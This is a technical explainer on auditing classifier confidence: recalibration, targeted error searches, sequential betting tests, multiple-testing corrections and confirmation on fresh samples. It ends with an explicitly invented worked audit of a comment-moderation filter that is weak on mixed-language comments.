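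An auditor can sometimes measure a group's calibration without a fully labelled sample. Futami and Ishida (2026), in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration*, show how to do it with confirmed positive cases and unlabelled data. Suppose 10% of all patients have a disease and 30% of the confirmed cases are over 80. Patients who are over 80 and have the disease then make up 3% of all patients. If 12% of all patients are over 80, a quarter of them have the disease, and an average predicted risk of 15% for that age group is too low. The calculation requires the overall rate of the disease, and the confirmed cases must be representative of all cases.

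### Correcting the confidence within a region

Methods that learn regions need many labels, but testing a specific suspicion can require only a few. If an auditor suspects that light coats are causing the errors in the 1,000 predictions, labelling 30 randomly chosen light-coloured animals should be enough. The recalibrated confidence of 0.905 implies about three errors among them, whereas the classifier would make about 15.

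The auditor can then fit a separate correction for the region, which would lower the confidence on light-coloured animals to about 0.50. This correction removes the excess confidence on the labels used to fit it, whether or not the region is real. Suppose the auditor picks a group of 20 pictures because eight of its predictions are wrong, although the true error rate for pictures of that sort is only 10%. The correction sets the confidence to 0.60, which matches the eight errors. It implies 40 errors among the next hundred such pictures, but only about ten occur.

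If the regional correction also removes the excess confidence on fresh pictures, knowing the region helps to predict accuracy. This supports a systematic error, but the auditor also has to rule out a poor fit of the original recalibration map. If the region consists mainly of predictions at 0.99 and the map leaves confidence too high at that score, a regional correction will remove the excess even without a systematic error. To check, the auditor can label pictures outside the region that received the same confidence and predicted class. If those show an equal excess, the map needs correcting for all such pictures, not just those in the region.

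The correction can succeed for a region as a whole even if the region has the wrong boundaries. For the 200 pictures with pale backgrounds, it would set the confidence to 0.725, which implies 55 errors, the number the classifier makes on average. But 50 of those errors are on the 100 pictures of light-coloured animals, where the new confidence implies only 27.5 errors. The other 100 pictures have five errors instead of 27.5, so the confidence on them is now much too low. The auditor can check for this by dividing the region again and comparing the two parts.

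Lowering a classifier's confidence to match its measured accuracy doesn't show why the two differed. In the earlier example, labellers mislabelled a fifth of the blurred pictures. Lowering the confidence on blurred pictures to 0.794 would match the apparent accuracy, including on new pictures labelled by the same people. But the classifier was right on 99% of the blurred pictures, so the correction would have made an accurate confidence wrong. The auditor should therefore relabel a sample of the inputs where the confidence looks too high before correcting anything.

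Even a well-founded correction to the confidence does not fix the 50 errors on the 100 light-coloured animals. But a firm that sends every prediction with confidence below 0.80 to a person would now review those 100 pictures and accept the other 900 unchecked.

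## Ruling out chance and selection

Even if every confidence is correct, some searches will by chance find more errors than expected. Chance matters most at high confidence, where an auditor expects so few errors that one or two extra can double the SDR.

### Small counts

Suppose an auditor labels 50 predictions, each with a recalibrated confidence of 0.90, and finds ten errors. The expected number is five, so the SDR is 2. If the confidence is right and the errors are independent, the number of errors follows a binomial distribution, and the probability of ten or more is 0.025. Now suppose the 50 predictions have a confidence of 0.99 and two are wrong. The SDR is 4, but the probability of two or more errors is 0.09, so this result is weaker evidence against chance even though its SDR is higher.

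The 95% interval for the true SDR is 1.0 to 3.4 based on the ten errors, and 0.5 to 14 based on the two errors. The second result is also sensitive to single labels. If relabelling turns one of the two errors into a correct prediction, the probability of finding at least as many errors by chance rises from 0.09 to 0.39.

When the confidences differ, the auditor can build up the exact distribution one item at a time. Let P(k) be the probability of k errors among the items so far, with P(0) = 1 before the first. Adding an item with confidence s gives

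new P(k) = s · P(k) + (1 − s) · P(k − 1)

After the last item, the auditor adds up P(k) for every k at or above the number of errors found. For 25 predictions at 0.99 and 25 at 0.81, the implied number of errors is again five, but the probability of ten or more is 0.019. Using the average confidence for all 50 would give 0.025, which is slightly too cautious.

These calculations treat the recalibrated confidence as known, but it is an estimate. Suppose the figure of 0.90 comes from 100 validation predictions, ten of which were wrong. The auditor is then comparing ten errors in 50 predictions with ten in 100. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that a random division of the 150 predictions would put at least ten of the 20 errors in the group of 50. That probability is 0.077, so the excess is no longer significant at the usual 5% level. With 1,000 validation predictions and 100 errors,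 it would be 0.029. For a map such as temperature scaling, the auditor can resample the validation data, refit the map and simulate errors from the new confidences. Thousands of repetitions show how often the simulated errors are at least as many as the observed ones.

A comparison with a matched random sample depends much less on the map. In one of the earlier invented results, a search found 21 errors in 100 items, and the random sample contained 10. Fisher's test gives a probability of 0.025 that the search would lead by at least that much by chance. After relabelling reduced the 21 errors to 13, the probability is 0.33, so chance is enough to explain the difference. If the samples cover several confidence bins, the auditor can shuffle the tags "searched" and "random" within each bin and see how often the difference is at least as large as the one observed.

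### Which kinds of selection bias the count

Whether an auditor's search biases the count depends on what the auditor knew when choosing each item. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, proved the basic result for weather forecasts. If a forecaster's probabilities are correct, then under any rule that picks days using only what was known the day before, including all earlier weather, the share of rainy days among those picked will match their average forecast in the long run. The result fails if the rule can use the day's own weather, because it could then pick only dry days.

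In an audit, the corresponding hypothesis is that every item's confidence is right, meaning that a prediction with confidence s is wrong with probability 1 − s, given the features the auditor uses and all the labels so far. A bandit search that has found several errors among white dogs will draw more white dogs, but under this hypothesis the next one with confidence 0.90 still has a 10% chance of being an error. The expected number of errors therefore stays correct when the auditor chooses items by their features or by earlier labels. This hypothesis is much stronger than ordinary calibration, c(s) = s. The light-coloured animals with a recalibrated confidence of 0.905 violate it, so a search that concentrates on them finds more errors than expected.

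A person who picks photographs by eye can break Dawid's condition without meaning to, because they can see when the classifier has labelled a dog "cat", and picking such photographs means picking errors. Near-duplicates cause a different problem. If a pool contains ten almost identical photographs of one terrier, each with a confidence of 0.90, the classifier may well get all ten right or all ten wrong. Ten errors could then occur 10% of the time, while the binomial calculation gives a chance of one in ten billion. The auditor should keep only one photograph from each set of near-duplicates.

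Choosing a region after seeing its labels biases the error count. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of every kind of input, and an auditor divides 1,000 labelled predictions made with 0.90 confidence into 50 groups of 20. Each group should contain about two errors, but there is an 89% chance that the worst group contains at least five. An auditor who reported only that group would usually report an SDR of 2.5 or more from luck alone.

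Choosing when to stop has a similar effect. Suppose an auditor labels predictions made at 0.90 confidence and stops at the first error or after five labels. An error on the first label gives an SDR of 10, and one on the fifth gives an SDR of 2. Even if the confidence is exactly right, the auditor finds an error 41% of the time, and the average SDR over many such audits is 2.03.

Classical calibration tests are valid only if the evaluation period is fixed in advance (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021, *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*). Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, simulated a user who compares two forecasts and may stop early. Tests with a nominal false alarm rate of 5% gave false alarms up to 15% of the time. The problem grows over longer periods. Someone who tests a stable model's calibration every day at the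 5% level will almost certainly get false alarms within a year, according to *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026).

An auditor can also choose the test after seeing the data. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test, a standard check on calibration in medicine, sorts predictions into bins and compares the actual and expected counts in each. Henzi, Puke and colleagues (2022), in *A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test*, applied it to one set of predictions of credit-card defaults in Taiwan. The p-value ranged from 0 to 0.91 depending on how they drew the bins, so a researcher could have made the same predictions pass or fail by choosing different bins.

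### A test that allows stopping at any time

A different calculation stays valid however the auditor chooses the next item and whenever the search ends. Let eᵢ be 1 if the i-th labelled prediction is wrong and 0 if it is correct. The running sum

Mₙ = Σ (eᵢ − (1 − sᵢ))

is the number of errors found minus the number implied. If every confidence is right, each new term averages zero, whatever has happened before. A sum with this property is a martingale, the mathematical model of a fair game. No rule for stopping within a fixed budget can move its average away from zero. In the example with at most five labels, the average number of errors and the average number implied are both 0.41. The average SDR was misleading because it averages ratios, and audits that stop early have tiny denominators.

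A fair game still has lucky streaks, and an auditor who waits for one may find it. To limit this, the auditor can turn the sum into a series of bets against the classifier. Starting with one unit of capital, the auditor chooses a stake λᵢ between 0 and 1/(1 − sᵢ) before seeing each label, and then multiplies the capital by

1 + λᵢ(eᵢ − (1 − sᵢ))

The upper limit on the stake keeps the capital from falling below zero. If the confidences are right, each factor averages 1, so the average capital stays at 1. Suppose the auditor stops betting as soon as the capital reaches 20. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever getting there is at most 5%, because otherwise those cases alone would lift the average above 1. An auditor who rejects the hypothesis at that point therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, however often they look. Since the stakes are never negative, the same limit holds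 if some confidences are too low.

Naming a suspected error rate r makes it easier to choose a stake. Henzi, Puke and colleagues show that an equivalent bet multiplies the capital by r/(1 − s) after an error and by (1 − r)/s after a correct prediction. At a confidence of 0.90 and with r = 20%, the capital doubles after an error and loses a ninth after a correct prediction. Ten errors in 50 labels bring it to 2¹⁰ × (8/9)⁴⁰, or 9.2. That isn't enough to reject, although the binomial probability for a sample fixed at 50 was 0.025. If errors kept turning up at 20%, the capital would typically pass 20 after about 70 labels. The test needs these extra labels because it lets the auditor stop at any time.

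Large faults show up quickly. On the light-coloured animals, with a recalibrated confidence of 0.905 and r = 50%, the capital reaches 25 after three errors and three correct predictions.

If r is a bad guess, the bet can lose money even when the classifier is overconfident. For example, the bet on 20% tends to lose if the true error rate is 12%. The auditor can instead split the initial capital among several values of r, since the combined capital obeys the same inequality. The auditor can also learn the stakes from earlier labels, as Henzi and colleagues do with isotonic regression.

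The stakes can also depend on features. *Bet on Features* (Antonov, Pibernik and colleagues, 2026) audited the forecasting model Chronos-2 on shop sales. The model forecast quantiles (levels that sales should stay below a stated share of the time) rather than classes, but the bets work in the same way. For quantiles near the middle, bets that ignored the context rarely revealed a fault, while bets that used promotions and Saturdays revealed many. An auditor of the cat-and-dog classifier could stake more whenever the next picture shows a light coat.

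The guarantee depends on choosing both the item and the stake before seeing the label. Henzi and colleagues warn that if an auditor already has all the labels, trying different orders and reporting the largest capital is another way to select a favourable result. When forecasts are made several periods ahead, new ones are issued before the earlier outcomes are known. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) shows that simply multiplying the factors then no longer allows stopping at any time. An auditor who sends pictures to labellers in batches should therefore fix the stakes for the whole batch and check the capital only when every label is back.

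Sequential methods usually need more data than a fixed-size test, but choosing items carefully can make up much of the difference. Lin and colleagues used bets of this kind to audit the labels of their Kenyan wildlife records, and had experts review mainly the groups of records where corrections were hardest to predict. They needed a median of 603 reviews to estimate the share of wrong labels to within two percentage points, compared with 4,021 for an older method that also allowed stopping at any time.

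Henzi and colleagues found that their betting test detected faults less often than the Hosmer–Lemeshow test. They don't consider this a problem, because people often run calibration tests on datasets so large that the classical test rejects even acceptable models. But an auditor with two hundred labels has little data, so the lower detection rate matters. The exact count is the better test if the budget is fixed and nobody will act on the results before the last label arrives.

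### What a rejection shows

A rejection means that either the confidence was too high on at least some of the searched items or something unlikely happened. Bennette and colleagues could prove overconfidence only from a random sample. The betting test also works for searches because it tests the stronger hypothesis that the confidence is right for every item the search might choose.

Ruling out chance and selection does not identify the cause. The recalibration map may fit badly at those scores, the data may have changed, the labels may be wrong, or the classifier may fail on a kind of input that the search tends to select. Any of these would make eᵢ exceed 1 − sᵢ on average.

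*Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) applies a more specific test to models that predict which American mortgages borrowers will repay early. When interest rates fall, more borrowers repay early than a model predicts, and the bank wants to know whether only the overall level has moved or the link between score and outcome has also weakened. The test takes the number of early repayments in each month as given and examines only which loans were repaid, so a general shift in the log-odds does not affect the result. On data from 2016 to 2025, the monitor of the overall level raised an alarm in January 2018, both for a model retrained every year and for one left unchanged. A test for too weak a link between score and outcome stayed below its threshold for both models. However, a third rule, which looks for any change in that link, flagged a weakening for the unchanged model in April 2018.

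Fisher's test on the searched and random items also takes the total number of errors as given, so an excess common to both samples cancels out. A significant difference then suggests something particular to the searched items, but the test doesn't identify what it is.

### The cost of testing many regions

Suppose an auditor tests 20 regions (light coats, pale backgrounds, blurred pictures and so on) at the 5% significance level, and the classifier's confidence matches its accuracy in all of them. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

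The simplest protection is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each region's p-value must then be at most 0.25%, which for 50 predictions at 0.90 takes 13 errors instead of ten. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It ranks the p-values of the L regions from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank r at which the p-value is at most q · r/L, and reports the first r regions. It is designed to keep the average share of false findings at or below q, so it allows a few false alarms in order to find more real faults.

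With bets, the auditor can start with one unit of capital in each of the 20 regions, bet separately in each, and average the results. If the average reaches 20, the classifier's confidence is wrong in at least one region, but the average doesn't show which. To name a particular region with the same protection against false alarms, the auditor needs that region's own capital to reach 400.

### Decoys and a holdout

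Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, tested another safeguard, which they call JANUS, on answers from the language model Claude Haiku 4.5. It starts from a list of yes-or-no properties, such as whether a question is long, and works as follows:

1. Split the examples into a discovery set and a holdout set. Fix the rule that defines the properties before looking at the discovery errors.
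2. On the discovery set, compute the difference in error rate between examples with and without each property.
3. Shuffle a property's yes and no values among the examples and compute the difference again. These shuffled properties, or decoys, show how large a difference chance can produce.
4. Choose the lowest threshold at which chance should account for at most 10% of the selected properties.
5. Report a selected property only if the difference on the holdout set has the same direction and is at least ten percentage points.

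For the fourth step, suppose six of ten real properties and ten of 200 decoys pass a threshold. One decoy in 20 passes, so we would expect about half a property in ten to pass by chance. That is about 8% of the six real properties that passed, which is low enough.

Repantis and colleagues ran one controlled audit, with questions they built to differ in difficulty, and two audits on public benchmarks. They also shuffled the errors 50,000 times, so that any reported pattern had to be false. Finally, they simulated a single real pattern to see how large it had to be before JANUS usually found it.

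| | Controlled audit | MuSiQue | LongBench v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 160 | 150 | 115 |
| Properties tested | 10 | 7 | 41 |
| Patterns confirmed | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Chance of a false report, JANUS | 3.3% | 2.6% | 8.5% |
| Chance of a false report, Benjamini–Hochberg | 1.4% | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| Difference found about 80% of the time | 36–37 points | 36–37 points | 46–47 points |

The six confirmed patterns represent fewer than six separate findings, because five of them involve questions that require a long chain of lookups across tables. The model was wrong on 65% of those questions, compared with 7.5% of the others. The sixth pattern is a lower error rate when the needed rows were near the ends of the tables.

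Benjamini–Hochberg at q = 10%, followed by the same holdout check, confirmed the same six patterns as JANUS and none on the benchmarks, with fewer false reports. When JANUS uses few decoys, it can report a false pattern because chance sometimes exceeds a threshold that none of the decoys happened to pass. Raising the number of decoys from 100 to 1,000 on LongBench v2 cut the chance of a false report from 8.4% to 3.7%. Repantis and colleagues don't claim that JANUS is better than the standard procedure, and on these results an auditor has no reason to prefer it.

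The holdout check is more useful. In a separate analysis of LongBench v2, examples with many names and similar phrases had an error rate 36 points lower than the rest on the discovery set, but only 5 points lower on the holdout set. The first figure was probably inflated because it was selected for standing out.

The benchmark errors may have had a pattern that JANUS missed. If a property raised the true error rate by 5 to 15 points, JANUS would have confirmed it in fewer than 10% of audits. With 40 examples on each side of the comparison, chance moves the measured difference by about 11 points in a typical sample. More data wouldn't help JANUS confirm true differences below its ten-point minimum, since a true difference of eight points becomes less likely to pass as the holdout set grows.

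JANUS also compares raw error rates, so it can flag inputs where errors are no more frequent than the classifier's low confidence implies. An audit of overconfidence should instead compare the excess error, eᵢ − (1 − sᵢ), or apply Benjamini–Hochberg to the exact probability for each region.

### Confirming on fresh items

A region suggested by a search must be confirmed separately. The auditor first writes down a description of the region that doesn't depend on the true label, such as "animals with light fur". The auditor then draws new items at random from those that fit the description, has them labelled, and compares the number of errors with the number expected from their recalibrated confidences. This comparison must leave out the labels that suggested the region, and the auditor may not change the description or the test once the new labels arrive.

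Fresh items can run out, as the white chihuahuas did in Lakkaraju and colleagues' search. An auditor can hold back half the pool before the search begins, or collect new pictures afterwards. Re-splitting the same labelled data isn't a fresh test, because its errors have already shaped the description.

Betting lets an auditor confirm a suspicion during the search. An auditor who begins to suspect light coats after ten labels can bet on them starting with the eleventh, so that only later evidence counts. But an auditor who drops a losing bet and opens another with new capital is testing many regions again, so the new bet has to use what remains of the old capital.

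Before labelling, the auditor should work out how likely the test is to detect a fault of the size that matters. For fresh items at a confidence of 0.90, the binomial distribution gives:

| Fresh labels | Errors needed | False confirmation if the confidence is right | Confirmation if the true SDR is 2 | Confirmation if the true SDR is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 4% | 37% | 76% |
| 50 | 10 | 2% | 56% | 96% |
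| 100 | 16 | 4% | 87% | over 99% |

With 20 labels, an auditor will usually miss a region where errors are twice as common as they should be. When the classifier's confidence is 0.99, detecting a doubled error rate 80% of the time takes roughly 900 labels.

Failing to confirm a fault in a small sample is therefore not evidence that the fault is absent. Suppose 50 fresh items with confidence 0.90 contain six errors. The SDR is 1.2 and the test doesn't reject, but the true SDR could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 2.4. The auditor should report that range, much as Modenesi and colleagues state which error sizes each pocket's interval rules out. With 48 errors in 400 items, the SDR would still be 1.2, but the range would narrow to 0.9 to 1.6, and the auditor could rule out errors in the region being twice as common as the confidence implies.

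## A complete audit worked through with numbers

The audit in this section and all its counts are invented. A website uses a filter to sort comments into "harmful" and "harmless", and it publishes a comment without human review when the filter is confident that the comment is harmless. An auditor wants to know whether these confident verdicts are reliable enough to skip the review. An error here is a harmful comment that the filter called harmless.

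### The counts

A search picks 200 confident "harmless" verdicts from last month's comments, and labellers judge 40 of them wrong. The filter's average confidence on these 200 is 0.97, which implies six errors, so the SDR is 40/6, or 6.67. Confidence this high is common in moderation. Liu and colleagues found that Llama-Guard, Llama-Guard3 and WildGuard made most of their predictions with 90% to 100% confidence.

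The auditor first checks whether the scores are too high everywhere. Of 2,000 validation verdicts with the same spread of confidence, 100 (5%) were wrong. Recalibration therefore lowers the average confidence on the searched items to 0.95, which implies ten errors, and the SDR falls to 4.

To check whether the data have changed, the auditor labels a matched random sample of 400 verdicts from the same month. The recalibrated confidence implies 20 errors, but the sample contains 32.

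New labellers then judge all 600 comments again, including those the filter seemed to get right, without seeing the filter's verdict or the old label. An auditor can't know in advance how much seeing the verdict would influence them. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) measured this bias in people labelling images and found it clear in some collections and weak or absent in others. Rechecking the apparent successes has a parallel in medicine, where *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* advises against retesting only the patients on whom a new test and an imperfect older one disagree.

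| | Search | Random sample |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts labelled | 200 | 400 |
| Errors implied by raw confidence | 6 | 12 |
| Errors implied by recalibrated confidence | 10 | 20 |
| Apparent errors | 40 | 32 |
| Apparent errors that were correct verdicts | 11 | 6 |
| Apparent successes that were errors | 3 | 2 |
| Real errors | 32 | 28 |

A similar recheck of the validation comments leaves their total at 100 errors. The random sample's real error rate is 28 in 400, or 7%, so 200 random verdicts with these confidences should contain 14 errors, but the search found 32.

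### Splitting the ratio into factors

These counts divide the original ratio into four factors:

40/6 = (10/6) × (14/10) × (32/14) × (40/32)

| Factor | Source of the excess | Value | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10/6 | Miscalibration seen on validation data | 1.67 | 1.4 to 2.0 |
| 14/10 | Changed data | 1.40 | 0.9 to 2.0 |
| 32/14 | What the search adds | 2.29 | 1.4 to 3.7 |
| 40/32 | Wrong labels | 1.25 | depends on the labellers |

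The ranges are wide because the counts are small. *Correction* (Ahn and Jeong, 2015) gives the usual formula for their limits. For the 28 errors in the random sample, the lower limit is the average count at which 28 or more errors would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the average at which 28 or fewer would occur equally often. These limits are 18.6 and 40.5, so 200 random verdicts should contain between 9 and 20 errors. Dividing by ten gives the range for changed data.

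That range includes 1, so the evidence that the data changed is weak. If the recalibrated confidence were exactly right for the pool, a sample of 400 would still contain 28 or more errors about 5% of the time. The evidence that the search finds errors at a higher rate than random sampling is much stronger. If the two rates were the same, a difference as large as 32 in 200 against 28 in 400 would occur less than once in a thousand audits.

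Neighbouring factors share a number, so a mistake in that number raises one factor and lowers the other. If the pool's true error rate were 5% instead of 7%, the factor for changed data would fall to 1 and the factor for the search would rise to 3.2.

The split also depends on the order of the steps. Suppose the auditor compares the search with the random sample before relabelling. The random sample's apparent error rate is 8%, which predicts 16 errors for the search. The factor for the search is then 40/16, or 2.50, and the factor for wrong labels is 16/14, or 1.14. Their product is still 2.86, but more of it is now attributed to the search. Relabelling removed a fifth of the search's apparent errors but only an eighth of the random sample's, so part of the 2.50 comes from the search finding wrong labels.

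Banks have the same difficulty when they explain why two runs of a forecast differ. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) shows that replacing the inputs one at a time always accounts for the whole difference, but each input's share can depend on the order in which they are replaced. It describes a remedy from game theory, the Shapley value, which averages each input's contribution over every possible order. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) uses Shapley values to divide a change in a model's performance among several changes in its data.

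In the comment audit, the geometric mean of each factor's values under the two orders is 2.39 for the search and 1.20 for wrong labels. A full Shapley calculation would cover all 24 orders of the four factors, but most of those need counts that nobody can collect, such as the number of errors the search would have found if the data hadn't changed. Stating the order and publishing the counts is simpler and lets readers recompute the factors.

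### Locating the weakness

The auditor reads the 32 real errors and notices that many of the comments mix two languages. Of the 200 searched comments, 60 mix languages, and 24 of those (40%) are errors. The other 140 contain eight errors, slightly fewer than the ten expected at the pool's 7% error rate. The excess errors in the search therefore all come from mixed-language comments, although the filter is about as confident on them as on the rest.

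*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) points out that even a random set of misclassified images has a high error rate. The auditor therefore counts a comment as mixed-language only if it contains at least three words from each of two languages, a fixed rule that doesn't depend on the true label.

Mixed language is a plausible weakness, but published tests of moderation systems have found conflicting effects. In *Conditional Reliability of Toxicity Signals for Multilingual and Code-Mixed Abuse Detection*, Chebolu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested Detoxify, an English toxicity model, on posts that mix Hindi and English. It caught 98.5% of the abusive posts with English profanity but only 6.7% of those with Hindi slurs in Latin letters.

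In *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026) had 3,017 English posts rewritten as a mixture of Tamil and English and gave both versions to the same filter. On the mixed versions, the share of hateful posts that the filter let through fell from 4.0% to 1.1%, but false alarms rose from 6.9% to 10.4% of harmless posts. The share of all posts sent to human reviewers rose from 13.8% to 29.7%.

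Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested a commercial text-safety service on invented messages. The service flagged 88.6% of the harmful English messages and between 95% and 100% of those that mixed Ukrainian with Russian or English. It did much worse on third-party reports of harm in progress, flagging only 63.6% of them, compared with 95.1% of messages from people doing harm. However, Tuzhykov sent these reports without the settings that the service offers for them.

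None of these figures can replace a test of the auditor's own filter. They are also shares of harmful messages, while the audit counts errors as a share of "harmless" verdicts. A filter that catches the same share of harmful comments in two groups will wrongly label more comments "harmless" in the group that contains more harmful comments.

### Confirming it on fresh comments

The auditor draws 150 fresh "harmless" verdicts at random from the mixed-language comments and 150 from the others, with the same spread of confidence in both sets. The recalibrated confidence of 0.95 implies 7.5 errors in each set. After blind labelling, the mixed-language set has 45 errors (30%) and the other set has 7 (4.7%). Dividing observed errors by expected errors gives SDRs of 6.0 and 0.93.

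The error rate fell from 40% in the search to 30% in the fresh set, as expected when a group is selected for its high error rate. *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (León and Anderson, 2026) describes the same effect in drug trials, where it is called the winner's curse. A set of 60 comments with a true error rate of 30% would contain 24 or more errors about 6% of the time. If the auditor had compared ten kinds of comment, each with 60 items and a true rate of 30%, the worst would have shown an error rate of about 39% on average. The search may also have picked the hardest mixed-language comments, while the fresh ones were drawn at random.

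León and Anderson correct for the curse without fresh data. They repeatedly apply small random changes to the estimates for all candidate groups, rerun the selection rule each time, and subtract the average overestimate. This requires a list of the groups the search could have chosen. An auditor who thought of a description while reading errors has no such list, so needs fresh data.

The confirmed description also explains the factor of 1.40 for changed data. Applying the rule to the earlier samples gives these counts:

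| | Validation data | Random sample |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed-language comments | 26 of 2,000 (1.3%) | 37 of 400 (9%) |
| Errors among them | 8 (31%) | 11 (30%) |
| Errors among the others | 92 of 1,974 (4.7%) | 17 of 363 (4.7%) |

The filter is no worse on either kind of comment than it was on the validation data, but there are now more mixed-language comments. The same weakness accounts for both factors, 1.40 and 2.29, because each factor describes one step of the audit and a single cause can affect several steps.

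The filter makes a systematic error on mixed-language comments and is also mildly overconfident in general, which recalibration corrects. On the other comments, its raw confidence implied an error rate of about 3%, but the actual rate is 4.7%. The website should use the recalibrated scores and lower the confidence on mixed-language comments further, to about 0.70. Sending those comments to human reviewers would give them 9% of the confident "harmless" verdicts to check and let them catch about two fifths of the errors. Training the filter on new mixed-language comments might fix the filter itself, but the auditor would need another fresh sample to find out.

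### If one result had been different

Suppose relabelling had left 64 errors in the random sample instead of 28. The pool's error rate would then be 16%, which predicts 32 errors for the search, the number it found. The factor for changed data would rise to 3.2, and the factor for the search would fall to 1. Because the map was right on the validation data, the pool has probably changed in a way that affects confident verdicts in general. The auditor should refit the map on the random sample, which would lower the average confidence to 0.84. The auditor should also run a fresh test on the mixed-language comments, since their 24 errors in 60 (40%) is still well above 16%.

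If relabelling had removed most of the search's errors, leaving 15, the search would have found about as many as the 14 expected from random draws. The factor for wrong labels would be 40/15, or 2.67, and the audit would show that the search had mostly found labelling mistakes. Guo reports such a case in ImageNet-V2, a newer set of test photographs, where 67% of the images that all 66 classifiers got wrong had a wrong label. In the comment audit, the wrong labels would probably come from labellers who could read only one of the two languages. The website should then have bilingual people label such comments and leave the filter's confidence on them unchanged.

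If the 150 fresh mixed-language comments had instead contained ten errors, the description would have failed its test. The error rate would be 6.7%, with a range of about 3% to 12%. That rules out anything near 40%, so the auditor would not have confirmed a systematic error on mixed-language comments. But chance would still be a poor explanation for 32 errors against 14, so the search probably found something that the description misses, such as one kind of slang. The auditor should then look for a better description and test it on another fresh sample.

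Rerunning a program that finds regions would not rule out a chance pattern in the labels, because every run learns from the same labels. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained their method several times from different random starting points, and the resulting fields correlated with each other at about 0.81 to 0.98. That agreement shows that the regions were not an accident of training. To test for chance patterns in the labels, the researchers separately shuffled them.

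Finally, suppose that recalibration had removed the excess. This would require 320 of the 2,000 validation verdicts to be wrong, giving a recalibrated confidence of 0.84 and 32 expected errors in the search. The random sample would then contain about 64 errors. The first factor would be 32/6, or 5.3, the next two would be 1, and the diagnosis would be miscalibration. The error rates in the search and the random sample are the same as in the first variation, but here the problem was already visible in the validation data. The website could correct the scores at once, without having to find out what had changed.

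### From results to a response

| Pattern of results | Verdict | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibrated confidence predicts the real errors in both the search and the random sample | Miscalibration | Use the recalibrated scores and reconsider the threshold for human review |
| Both contain more real errors than recalibrated confidence predicts, by a similar factor | Changed data, or a map that never fitted | Test the map on held-out validation data, then refit it on the random sample |
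| The search exceeds the random sample, but relabelling removes most of the difference | Wrong labels | Correct the labels, find out why people made the mistakes and recheck the validation labels |
| The search exceeds the random sample after relabelling, and the described kind of input repeats the excess on fresh items | Systematic error | Send that kind to a person or correct its confidence separately, and gather training data for a repair |
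| The search exceeds the random sample after relabelling, but the described kind does not repeat the excess | Unexplained excess | Write a new description and test it on new items |
| The search exceeds the random sample by no more than chance allows | No verdict | Report the range and label more items if a fault within it would matter |
| Neither contains an excess | No fault found among the inputs searched | Report how large a fault the audit could have missed |

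An audit can match more than one row, as this one does with miscalibration and a systematic error.

### What an audit report must state

The website's users would learn little from a single error rate. The European Commission says the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation. The Commission's *Implementing Regulation laying down templates concerning the transparency reporting obligations* set a common format, with the first reports due at the beginning of 2026. For the invented filter, an error rate of 7% among confident "harmless" verdicts would be accurate, but it would hide the 30% rate on mixed-language comments.

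How much a reader should trust an audit can depend on small details. Tuzhykov ran every case three times on the same release of the service, and 3.2% of the cases received a different decision at least once. That is about the same as the 3% error rate implied by a confidence of 0.97. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities in AI models, developers should report the exact version tested and details of the grading. Some details, such as a description of a filter's weak spot, can help an attacker. The standard recommends leaving these out of the public report, giving them to an independent body and publishing that body's statement.

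A reader needs the following to judge an audit:

- the exact version of the classifier, the dates and settings of the runs, and how often repeated runs gave different decisions
- who paid for the audit, and who chose and labelled the items
- where the pool came from, and which predicted class and range of confidence the search covered, with a note on whether that range refers to raw or recalibrated scores
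- the recalibration method, the information it used, the number of validation items and errors at the confidences searched, and the result of a check on held-out data
- the rule by which the search chose items, and the rule for stopping
- the size of the random sample and how the auditor matched it to the search
- what counted as an error, what the labellers could see, how many labels changed in each direction, and how many cases stayed in dispute
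- the errors found and the errors implied at every step, with ranges and the order of the steps
- the exact description of any kind of input that the audit blames, when the auditor fixed it, and how many other kinds the auditor examined
- the results on fresh items, both inside and outside that kind
- the size of fault that the audit could have missed, and any details withheld from the public version
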